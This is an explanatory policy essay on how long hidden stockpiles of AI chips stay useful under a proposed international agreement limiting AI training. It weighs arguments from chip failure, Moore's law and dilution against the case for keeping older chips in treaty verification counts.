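# How long stockpiled AI chips stay useful, and whether treaty verifiers can discount old ones

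## What a hidden stock of AI chips is and how chips lose value

AI chips, also called AI accelerators, are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best known are Nvidia's A100 and H100 and the TPUs that Google designs for its own data centres. They are expensive. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that an H100 has sold for more than $25,000 on average. Training a leading model takes thousands of AI chips, and very few factories can make them. Most proposals for an international agreement to limit AI training therefore work by controlling the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would find existing chips, track new ones from the factory onwards and check how all of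 them are being used.

Finding existing chips is harder than tracking new ones. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect the tracking of new production to work well, because so few firms make the chips and their key components, and they expect the search for chips already sold to fail first. They add that if tracking works, the search matters only at the start, since no new chips can reach a secret site afterwards. If a state leaves 100,000 chips out of its declaration on the day an agreement begins and never gets another one, what could it still train with them five years later?

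If the answer is "very little", the verifier (the state or international body that checks compliance) can worry less each year about old chips missing from the first declaration. If the answer is "nearly as much as on the first day", those chips remain a concern for as long as they run. Legacy stock means all AI chips made before the agreement's tracking began, declared or not. Hidden stock means the chips that a party holds without declaring them. The 100,000 chips in the example belong to both categories.

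### Measuring what a chip can do

Training a model consists almost entirely of multiplying and adding decimal numbers. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. An accelerator does many thousands of these at once, keeps the numbers in fast memory beside the processor, and exchanges results with neighbouring chips over high-speed links. The size of a training run is the total FLOP it takes, and the speed of a chip is the FLOP it can do per second. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training, and at about twice that with less precise 8-bit numbers.

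No training run gets the full peak out of its chips. They spend part of the time waiting for data, for each other, or for a restart after a fault. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. Scher and colleagues assume 50% when they estimate what training runs cost; 40% is a somewhat more cautious figure. The compute of a run is then a simple product:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

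One H100 running for a year (about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds) at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic performs 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7, or about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Because the terms multiply, more of one can make up for less of another. A party that has lost half its chips can reach the same total by running the rest for twice as long, unless the run becomes so long that the party would do better to start again with newer methods.

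Chips differ in speed, so the number of chips in a stock is a poor measure of its computing power. The usual measure is the H100-equivalent, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a running dataset of who holds the world's AI chips, calculates this by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. An A100 counts as slightly less than a third of an H100.

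The unit can overstate or understate the performance of old chips. It reflects only peak arithmetic speed and ignores memory, the links between chips and the utilisation that a real run achieves. All of these may be worse on an older model, in which case the unit overstates its performance. The unit can understate performance when a chip cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, because Epoch AI then divides the chip's 16-bit speed by the H100's 8-bit speed. In a run that uses 16-bit numbers throughout, such a chip would do about twice as well against an H100 as its official figure suggests.

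### Three ways to lose value

When people say AI chips "last" three, five or eight years, they often mean different things. A chip can break, it can keep working but no longer earn enough to cover its costs, or it can keep working while others acquire so many better chips that it matters little by comparison. All three hurt a company that rents out computing power, but a state that trains in secret is in a different position.

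One way a hidden stock loses value is through breakage. For a company, a dead chip is a running cost, because it can make a warranty claim or buy another. A state with a hidden stock can't make that claim, and once tracked production has closed off supply, every permanent failure shrinks the stock unless the state put spares aside or can still smuggle some in. The annual failure rate, the share of chips that need replacing each year, therefore matters more to the secret programme than to the company, and these failures directly reduce the number of chips in the formula above.

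A working chip becomes economically obsolete when it no longer earns more than it costs to run, or more than a replacement would earn in its place. A cloud company has limited electricity at each site, and new chips could use the same power to do more computing and earn more revenue, so the company may unplug old chips long before they fail. Epoch AI assumes a typical lifespan of three to six years when deciding how far back to count Nvidia's sales, but that lifespan can end with a fault or a decision to upgrade. A state that trains AI in secret has no customers and no rental price to beat, so it may still run chips that a company would scrap. If it can't get better chips, it also has no replacement to compare the old ones with.

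Power use still matters to such a state because it makes a site easier to find. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Older chips need more electricity for the same work, so a hidden site full of them is larger and hotter than one with new chips. This gives a state a reason to prefer newer chips or to spread old ones over several buildings, but a much weaker reason to throw old ones away.

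A hidden stock also loses value through dilution, because its share of the world's computing power shrinks as the total grows. In September 2024 the largest AI data centre in the world, Colossus 1, had a computing power of 100,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since then. Total computing capacity has grown at a similar rate, rising by a factor of 2.6 in a year, according to Li in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. If that rate held for five years, a fixed stock's share of the world total would fall by a factor of more than 100. Josh You reports in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Google's TPUs alone added 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, which is twenty times the stock in the example.

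Dilution is serious for a company, because its customers can switch to a competitor with more and better chips. Its effect on a secret programme depends on the programme's goal. A state trying to keep up with rivals who train openly would fall far behind, but a state trying to train a model that everyone else has agreed not to train loses nothing in absolute terms, because the amount of computing its chips can do does not depend on how many chips others have. The growth figures also come from a world without an agreement. An agreement that capped chip production or stopped large training runs would slow dilution, perhaps to almost nothing, and the hidden stock would then keep a larger share of the world's computing power than past trends suggest.

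Algorithmic progress, by contrast, makes an old chip more useful over time, because better methods let developers train a model of a given ability with less compute. Scher and colleagues would restrict AI research as well as chips partly for this reason.

### How many chips might be hidden

Nobody outside the chip companies has an exact count of the world's AI chips. For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts from the company's reported revenue, splits it between chip models using remarks to investors, and divides by estimated prices. For the Blackwell generation, Nvidia's successor to the H100, this method gave 2.54 million chips up to October 2025, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said 3 million. The match is good enough for most purposes, but the difference of around 460,000 chips is more than four times the hidden stock of 100,000 in the example. A verifier therefore could not detect a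 stock of that size from public sales data and would need the manufacturers' own shipping records.

Koopmanschap and Barten draw the most useful breakdown for a verifier from Epoch AI's data. Of 20.2 million chips, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole, and 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would trace most of these 4.5 million as well and leave on the order of a million unaccounted for, though this last figure is their judgement rather than a count.

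The "chips" in that estimate are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which again implies a total of about 20 million. The number of physical chips in the untraced part could be higher or lower than the H100-equivalent figure, depending on their age.

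These totals are for the end of 2025, and the stock has grown a great deal since. Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that Epoch AI's list of more than 60 very large data centres, running or under construction, came to about 12 million H100-equivalents by July 2026. This was roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute, which implies something like 44 million H100-equivalents worldwide. The figure is rough because some of those sites were unfinished.

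Most of the 3.36 million untraced chips probably sit in ordinary data centres whose owners are too small for Epoch AI to list, so an untraced chip is not necessarily hidden. The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, shows how uncertain such gaps are. According to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips up to November 2025, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 when it audited the company. US officials suspected that some of the rest had gone to China, which Megaspeed denies. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, but did not say how many it found there. A treaty inspector would face the same kind of dispute, probably with less access than Nvidia had.

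The location of chips can be unknown even when their owner is known. At the time of the 20.2 million count, Epoch AI had identified the buildings housing only 15% of the total.

Smuggling into China gives a better idea of how many chips people can move despite attempts to stop them. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country through the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of China's AI computing power.

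Epoch AI made this estimate in two ways. First, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted the total for allegations that may be false and for undetected smuggling. Second, it multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by the volume each seems to handle. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, respectively. Their closeness is reassuring, but both depend on a guess about what remains unseen. For the first, Epoch AI assumed that 10% to 80% of the trade was detected, and that range accounts for most of the width of the final estimate.

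Later evidence suggests the trade was large and has not stopped. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) compares customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces routes through Chinese universities and transshipment in Southeast Asia that were still active this September. Grunewald cites a press report that one network moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China, though it is unclear how many passed through Megaspeed.

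Smuggled chips are not automatically part of a hidden stock either. They are hidden from American customs, but selling them is legal within China and dealers have advertised them on online marketplaces, so the Chinese government could find and declare many of them if it joined an agreement. It could also hide chips that Chinese companies had bought lawfully or that Huawei had made in China. The smuggling estimate is useful mainly as a sign of scale, because a secret stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be much smaller than the amount people have already moved in defiance of a major power.

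### Thresholds, and what a discount would be

How much these numbers matter depends on what an agreement forbids. The usual method is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which the agreement bans or regulates a run. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found thresholds in four. One is the draft by Scher and colleagues. The others, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The last column below applies the earlier formula, at 10^15 FLOP per second and 40% utilisation.

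| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | H100s that would reach the ban level in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | about 80 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none given | about 800 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | about 80,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | about 80,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The two highest limits would allow runs up to twice that size, while the lowest would ban anything above one five-hundredth of it. Scher and colleagues deliberately chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous. They would also ban any group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Miotti and colleagues would also cap a cluster's speed at 10^19 FLOP per second, and Aguirre would cap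 it at 10^20. These caps equal about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s running at their 16-bit peak.

The four limits on total compute span a factor of a thousand, so the effect of losing old chips depends heavily on which limit applies. A new stock of 100,000 H100s could exceed any of them within a year. If half the stock were lost, exceeding a limit of 10^27 FLOP would take a year and a half or more, which might give inspectors enough time to find the site. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, the stock could lose 99% of its chips and the remaining thousand would still exceed it in about a month.

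Discounting old chips means giving them less weight, or none, in the estimate of what a party could secretly train. For each generation, a verifier would multiply the number of chips that might be missing by their speed and by a weight between zero and one. If the weight for the A100 were zero, inspectors would stop looking for A100s and would not ask a party to explain gaps in its records of them. A milder rule might lower the weight each year to allow for chips that have probably failed. Either rule would save a good deal of work, because the oldest chips have the worst records and have often changed hands.

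The weight given to old chips has to match a loss that the hidden stock actually suffers. Expected failures can justify a lower weight, but a fall in rental prices gives little reason to lower it for a state that does not rent its chips out. An A100 already counts as less than a third of an H100 in the total because it is slower, so a verifier who also halves its weight for being slow counts the same loss twice.

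## The view that older chips can be discounted

There are three separate arguments for discounting old chips, made by people who were mostly writing about other subjects. A reader of a policy scenario thinks the chips will break. A computer scientist who designed a monitoring system expected better chips to make old ones matter less. The team behind the scenario thinks a hidden stock would be too small a share of the world's computing power to allow much progress quickly. A verifier could accept any one of these arguments and reject the others.

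### Wear

The scenario is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and four colleagues published in July 2026. It describes what they would like to happen rather than what they expect. In Plan A, which they recommend, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development, move nearly all AI chips into data centres that each side can audit, and delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. The more drastic Plan S halts frontier development altogether.

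In the discussion AI Futures Project opened for the scenario, one reader proposed destroying many existing chips along with the factories and machines that make new ones. One of the scenario's writers objected that a covert project with 100,000 GPUs (the type of AI chip Nvidia sells) might then gain a real strategic advantage. The reader gave several reasons to worry less, including a bracketed remark that GPUs "probably mostly break after about 5 years of use", which would hurt a project that could not get new ones.

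The reader offered the five years as a personal understanding and cited no failure data. "Mostly" is also vague, but we can estimate a range of annual failure rates from it. At a constant rate, about 13% of the surviving chips would fail each year if half failed within five years, and about 37% if nine in ten did. Some people give a life of one to three years for chips in heavy use, which would raise both rates.

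However, the failure rate may not be steady. Parts can wear out with age, so few chips might fail in the first four years and most soon afterwards. Records from young data centres could provide evidence against a steady rate of 13% or 37%, but they could not rule out a sudden rise in failures in the fifth or sixth year. Only records from chips that have run for longer than that could show whether such a rise occurs.

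The argument also holds only if the failures are permanent and the state has no spares and no way to smuggle in more. The five years are years "of use", so a state that kept half its chips switched off in a warehouse might get another five years out of them, if storage did not damage them.

Others in the discussion expected the hidden stock to shrink for different reasons. One thought that a buy-back programme would tempt people to sell hidden chips, that new leaders and staff would lead to leaks, and that intelligence agencies would learn more each year. Another noted that chips would become more expensive once nobody made new ones. A higher price might tempt an official to sell, but it also gives the owner a reason to repair a chip that a company would throw away today. None of this depends on a chip's age, so it gives a verifier little basis for weighting one generation below another.

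If its premises hold, wear removes computing power from the stock, and a verifier can fairly lower the weight of old chips to match. Whether the verifier can ignore them entirely depends on the limit in the agreement. At a loss of 13% a year, a stock of 100,000 H100s would take less than two years to fall below the 80,000 or so that could reach 10^27 FLOP in a year. It would take about half a century to fall below the 80 that could reach the 10^24 FLOP limit of Scher and colleagues. Even at 37% a year, it would take about fifteen years. Wear therefore justifies a weight of zero only if the limit is high or nearly all the chips fail.

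### Faster new chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a system for checking compliance with rules on large training runs. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a copy of the part of a model held in the chip's memory. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and compare the saved copies with the owner's training records. Governments would also follow new chips through the supply chain so that nobody could build up an untracked stock.

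Chips sold before such a system existed are a gap in it. Shavit wrote that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to upgrade them or even find them. But Shavit added that their importance "may gradually decrease with Moore's Law".

In 1965, the engineer Gordon Moore observed that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. In the usual version of Moore's law, the interval is about two years. Transistors are the switches that carry out a chip's operations, so a chip with more of them can generally do more arithmetic per second. If speed also doubled every two years, a six-year-old chip would do one-eighth as much work as a new one in the same time.

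As with dilution, though, an old chip can still do the same work even as it becomes less important relative to newer ones. Similarly, when investors give AI chips an economic life of two or three years, they mean how long a chip can compete for customers.

Shavit cares about relative performance because the models that society most needs time to adapt to may be those at the frontier, and training them may continue to take large numbers of chips that governments can monitor. If the largest training runs keep growing, a stockpile that could once have trained a leading model will later be able to train only a model well behind the frontier.

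This makes old chips unimportant only if the danger stays at the frontier and the frontier keeps moving. The frontier might not keep moving under an agreement that halts large training runs or the development of better chips. Improved training methods also make the danger less likely to stay at the frontier. Scott Alexander, a blogger who did some of the writing for *AI 2040*, warns in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that an AI that takes a city-sized data centre to train today may later take only academic-grade hardware. A few scattered supercomputers could then be enough to cheat. Alexander attributes the drop in required hardware to better chips as well as better algorithms. A state with only old chips wouldn't benefit from the new chips, but it could still use the algorithms.

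Shavit also cautions that untracked AI chips, together with consumer processors that can train models less efficiently, set a lower bound on the size of the training run that the system can reliably detect. Inspectors may be able to show that no monitored chip took part in a forbidden run, but they learn nothing about the unmonitored ones. If the unmonitored chips could perform 10^27 FLOP in a year, a run of 10^26 FLOP could take place entirely on them without appearing in any log.

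Within a year, the 100,000 H100s in the running example could exceed any of the four training limits compared earlier. A verifier that could not rule out a hidden stock of that size therefore could not certify that a party was keeping to any of those limits. Moore's law does not reduce the computation such a stock could perform, which falls only when chips fail or inspectors find them.

The number of chips in question has also grown since Shavit wrote, from hundreds of thousands in 2023 to tens of millions of H100-equivalents, and many are recent models. If an agreement began in 2029, its legacy stock would include today's best chips.

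Under a fixed compute limit, therefore, faster new chips are no reason to ignore old ones, or to discount them more than counting in H100-equivalents already does. The case for discounting old chips is stronger if the limit rises with the frontier. In Plan A, as Alexander describes it, the two countries jointly raise a ceiling on AI capabilities. Under that sort of rule, a verifier could stop looking for a stock of chips once it was confident that they could no longer train anything above the ceiling. The verifier would have to account for better algorithms as well as better chips.

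### A small share of the total

In a branch of *AI 2040* in which China cheats, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.25% of the world's roughly 200 million at the start of 2029. One of the scenario's writers gave these figures in the AI Futures Project discussion to explain why the covert project progresses so slowly.

The estimate of hidden compute starts from how many chips a search would miss. Alexander explains that most AI chips are hard to hide because they sit in enormous data centres that use as much electricity as entire power plants produce. Customer records from Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC and others would help investigators trace the rest. Alexander reports that the team expects to find 98.5% of existing chips this way, leaving 1.5% hidden. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the scenario's writers,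 similarly said that about 99% of relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare.

The scenario's supplement on covert projects treats the problem as diversion. A passage that a reader quotes under AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* considers a competent Chinese effort that begins a year before the deal. It gives an 80% confidence interval of 0.1% to 1.4% for the share of the world's AI computing power that China could acquire without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of detection.

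The 500,000 in the scenario is a third of the team's median estimate. If 1.5% of the 200 million chips were missing, the hidden stock would be 3 million, six times the scenario's figure. The dilution argument gets weaker as the hidden stock grows, so a verifier that relied on it would need to know which of these figures was closest.

The estimate's assumptions about hardware failure are less clear. The reader who raised the five-year life did not remember the supplement addressing it. When the team briefly explains the covert project's slow progress, it mentions the project's limited compute, the algorithms it can learn from others and the risk of detection, but not broken chips. Adding failures would slow the project further if the model leaves them out. If the model already includes them, a verifier should not apply a separate discount for wear.

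Another reader asked why a covert project would need ten years or more to do what leading companies had been about to do in one. The answer was that the project would have far fewer chips. In the list of suggestions for further work, AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenfold cut in compute makes an intelligence explosion six times slower (80% confidence interval 3.5 to 8 times). An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve their successors.

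According to a comment posted on the team's behalf under Mowshowitz's *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), the covert project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading companies had before the deal. If the same rule holds at that scale, progress would be about 14 times slower (6 raised to the power log10(30)), so a year of progress would take about 14 years. Using the ends of the confidence interval gives a range of 6 to 22 years. The result roughly matches Alexander's estimate of "somewhere north of a decade" for a project using the missing 1.5%.

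This comparison is with the compute that companies had before the deal. Later growth in declared computing power does not slow the hidden project. The calculation also does not depend on the age of the chips, so a hidden stock of new chips with the same total speed would take just as long. If the chips keep working, each year brings the project closer to its goal. A slow start may give inspectors more time to find the site, but it does not justify ending the search after five years.

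Growth in the world's stock of compute matters for a different claim by Kokotajlo, that a project using smuggled chips could not keep up with declared ones. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson quotes the team's supplement on compute, which has the world's stock growing about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 and more slowly after that. Davidson estimates that the stock would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, so a fixed hidden stock would become a tiny fraction of the total.

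The team chose this growth partly to make covert projects less of a threat. Algorithms can spread to a hidden site in a way that computing power cannot, so Plan A holds back algorithmic progress and lets the declared stock of chips grow. Davidson leans towards starting with constant hardware and gradual software improvements, partly because a huge stock of chips would make an intelligence explosion much faster if the deal collapsed. But Davidson acknowledges that software improvements would probably leak to covert projects. A constant declared stock would also end the dilution.

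Even in Plan A, dilution could reverse suddenly. The plan relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country builds its data centres where the other can destroy them if the first breaks the deal. Each country also keeps a reserve, equal to its computing power before the deal, that is not exposed to this threat. If the two sides destroyed each other's exposed data centres, total computing power would fall towards its pre-deal level, and the hidden stock would again be a much larger share of it. The team estimates a roughly 50% chance that the deal dissolves or badly degrades before 2040.

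The AI Futures Project still considers hidden chips a risk. It gives a covert project about a 10% chance of building AI that outperforms top human experts before 2040 without being detected. It also says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. In the scenario, confidence in 2040 that no such project exists comes from new technology, such as lie detectors and better verification methods, and not from the age of the chips.

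If an agreement is meant only to stop a secret project from overtaking the declared ones, verifiers could be justified in ignoring a stock of chips that makes up a small enough share of the world's compute, whatever its age. But if the agreement bans training above a fixed amount of compute, that share doesn't determine whether the stock could be used to break the ban. At most, verifiers could use it to decide which gaps to investigate first.

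The writer who discussed the 100,000 hidden GPUs made a similar distinction. The GPUs would give little strategic advantage in Plan A, where declared computing power keeps growing, but might give a larger one in Plan S. The writer imagined a world in 2040 that had gone a decade without AI progress, except for a covert project that had made its algorithms ten to a hundred times more efficient and was a few years from automating AI research. With no new chips being made, neither Moore's law nor dilution would hold that project back. But it would need most of its GPUs to still work after ten years, and the reader who answered expected most of them to break after about five.

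## The view that older chips must stay in the count

Scher and colleagues anticipate and reject the dilution argument. They argue that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total, and they want every data centre that could train superintelligence to be monitored.

They also doubt that voluntary measures would bring old chips under monitoring. If monitoring were voluntary, some owners would refuse, and the United States and China would each assume that the other was holding some chips back. A software update could make chips report their location, but owners could decline to install it. Inspectors would have to know where the old chips are and be able to reach them.

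### Which chips the rule covers

The draft agreement has no cut-off by age. It counts a chip as advanced if it was made with a 28-nanometre or finer manufacturing process. The industry adopted that process around 2011, so the definition covers practically every processor used for large-scale AI training. The agreement defines AI chips as advanced chips designed mainly for AI, plus any others that can be effectively repurposed for it. Scher and colleagues admit that no clear line separates AI chips from the rest, so they rely on the total capacity of a group of chips.

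A "covered chip cluster" is any set of AI chips with more computing speed or more memory than 16 H100s (1,280 gigabytes of memory). Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, are in servers linked at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work together over a network. A warehouse of unplugged A100s counts under this definition. Each party would have 120 days to find its covered clusters, declare them and move them into monitored facilities. Smaller sets could stay where they are as long as nobody combined them.

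The memory limit matters most for older chips, because memory has grown more slowly than speed. The table applies both limits to some Nvidia models, including the 2017 V100, using Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip | Most chips allowed by speed | Most chips allowed by memory | Speed of the largest uncovered group, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 80 GB | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| A100, 80 GB | about 50 | 16 | about 5 |
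| A100, 40 GB | about 50 | 32 | about 10 |
| V100, 32 GB | about 126 | 40 | about 5 |

Three ordinary servers with eight 80-gigabyte A100s each are together slower than eight H100s, but the rule still covers them because of its memory limit. Scher and colleagues added that limit to stop people from training a model across many small unmonitored groups of chips. As a side effect, it treats old chips more strictly than their speed alone would justify.

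Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 H100s as a compromise, since a lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce. At 50% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the amount of computation at which their agreement requires monitoring, and two years to reach the amount it bans. Few private individuals own that many, since 16 cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

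The proposed timetable starts with the largest sites. Authorities would register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100 and the rest within two years. These deadlines roughly match the time a cluster would need to complete a banned run, which is about 12 days for 1,000 H100-equivalents and 117 days for 100. A cluster of old chips would get the same deadline as a cluster of new ones with the same total speed.

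Chip age matters in two parts of the plan. To check declarations, Scher and colleagues would collect sales records for "the previous few years". If an agreement began in 2029, those records might not cover an A100 sold in 2021. The plan would also let members trade chips more freely than chip-making machines because, the researchers write, the lifecycle of AI chips is typically only a few years. They give no evidence for this, and do not say whether the lifecycle ends because the chip fails or because its owner buys a better one, though a hidden stock would shrink only if chips failed.

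### Chips that inspectors cannot monitor

If inspectors cannot tell whether a group of chips is doing forbidden work, the draft agreement requires the owner to switch the chips off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. An old chip with weak security features therefore needs more attention than a modern one. Scher and colleagues think even current chips probably have flaws that would let an owner defeat remote monitoring, so inspectors would have to be on site at first. They are optimistic that engineers could fit better monitoring to old chips within one or two years, but only if someone is already tracking those chips.

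Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reach a similar view of chips that predate an agreement. They suggest that a verifier could check the location and owner of random samples of chips, from the factory to their destruction. They say that existing chips "would be a challenge" for this method, though inspectors could perhaps locate many of them afterwards. They also consider chips that block forbidden work, but this method would not cover older clusters until someone had found them by other means, such as satellite images and informants.

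Baker and colleagues warn that chips with security flaws may need replacing, and that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A cheaper option is to attach separate devices to existing chips, such as sensors that record their power use or taps that copy the data passing between them. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues also propose installing special verification hardware in data centres, which they think could make rules on data-centre computing verifiable within about five years. But inspectors can attach such devices only to chips they have found, so the devices would not cover a hidden stock.

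### Smaller stocks and weaker detection

Koopmanschap and Barten give a reason why a hidden stock could become more dangerous as it ages. As training methods improve, the compute needed for a dangerous ability may fall. An agreement meant to prevent that ability would then have to lower its compute threshold. A smaller stock would then be enough to break the agreement, and smaller stocks are harder to find. A hidden site that was too weak to matter when the parties signed could therefore matter five years later, even with no added chips.

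Scher and colleagues cite a past trend in which the compute needed to train a model fell threefold a year. If that trend continued, a model that takes 100,000 H100s to train today would take about 11,000 in two years and about 1,200 in four. A hidden stock would have to lose two-thirds of its chips every year to cancel that gain. The gain would be smaller if a ban on research slowed the development of new training methods or kept them from reaching the hidden site.

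Koopmanschap and Barten then describe what an observer could see from outside sites of decreasing size. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat. It needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, yet the computers fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so the site would look odd. A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and uses a type of air conditioning found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

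Electricity records become less useful in the same way. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, while 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, about what 100 H100s need. Many other businesses use as much power as the smallest of these data centres. A state could also generate its own power, which would not appear in a utility's records. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think inspectors could rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state tried hard to conceal it, although they expect the top of that range to be difficult to hide.

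How serious this is depends on the limit. A site with 10,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation performs about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. That is more than 100 times Scher and colleagues' limit, but the site would need eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP. A verifier enforcing a limit of 10^27 FLOP could tolerate one such site, as long as several of them could not share the work.

Old chips are somewhat easier to detect than these figures imply. An A100 draws up to 400 watts and an H100 up to 700, but the A100 has less than a third of the H100's computing power. A site full of A100s would therefore reach 10 megawatts with little more than half the computing power of a site full of H100s. But this doesn't help inspectors much with a site that is already far below the limit of detection.

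Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that little evidence supports the figure of 10,000. It rests on one analysis, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. In the sample, the program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four misses by one program do not show that smaller sites are undetectable. Koopmanschap and Barten say that more effort might reveal them and that intelligence agencies may have better methods. They also say that researchers have studied deliberate concealment too little, so the true position could be worse than their estimate.

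They also consider only AI accelerators, and leave open whether consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors could break an agreement too. They are confident that inspectors can control chips once they have found them, but not if the chips are older or general-purpose ones without built-in security features. External devices might be enough for those chips, but the paper leaves this open. Their case for keeping old chips in the count is therefore stronger on how hard the chips are to find than on what inspectors should do after finding them.

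### Tracking chips instead of buildings

If small sites are so hard to see, a verifier can try to track the chips themselves. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend both tracking chips and looking for data centres, with more reliance on tracking chips.

They are mainly worried about distributed training, in which several distant sites work on one model. A state could split 100,000 H100s among 20 sites of 5,000. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes and less than the 10 megawatts at which Clymer's program was reliable. The state could put the chips in existing data centres, of which about 500 worldwide have more than 10 megawatts of capacity. It might even power them with naval reactors. Scher and Thiergart suppose, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that splitting the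 work might cost 30% more than using one site, and say that a determined state could easily afford it. Harack and colleagues assume almost no loss of efficiency, because they want their proposals to work even in bad conditions. They conclude that rules must cover small data centres as well as large ones.

A search for buildings would also turn up too many data centres that do other work. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that more than 80% of data centre electricity goes to non-AI work. Some of these buildings house classified government networks, and a state would resist letting foreign inspectors into them. Inspectors who did get in would still mainly want to know whether the building held AI chips and what the chips were doing.

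Monitoring the fewer than 20 factories that make new chips does not account for chips that left them years ago, and Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of those. They therefore want governments to start before any agreement exists, by tracking H100 resales and offering universities and small companies tax incentives to keep their chips in large data centres. Tracking older chips means reconstructing who sold what to whom, which is easier while the sellers are still in business and the first buyers still have the chips.

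### Why a state would keep old chips

Scher and Thiergart warn against confusing what AI companies do to save money with what a state could do if it had to. They have in mind a state willing to spend billions of dollars on a secret project and perhaps billions more on hiding it. Such a state would judge an old chip by whether it still helped finish the run.

Scher and Thiergart's figure for 5,000 H100s implies that 100,000 would draw about 120 megawatts. At an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year's electricity would cost about $84 million. Buying the same number of chips again at $25,000 each would cost $2.5 billion, if the state could find a seller. The electricity bill would therefore give the state little reason to retire the chips it already has.

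Scher and Thiergart suggest that verification should make cheating much harder, for instance by making a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long. Using old chips slows a run far less than that. A run on A100s takes a little over three times as long as the same run on an equal number of H100s, if both use 16-bit arithmetic equally efficiently.

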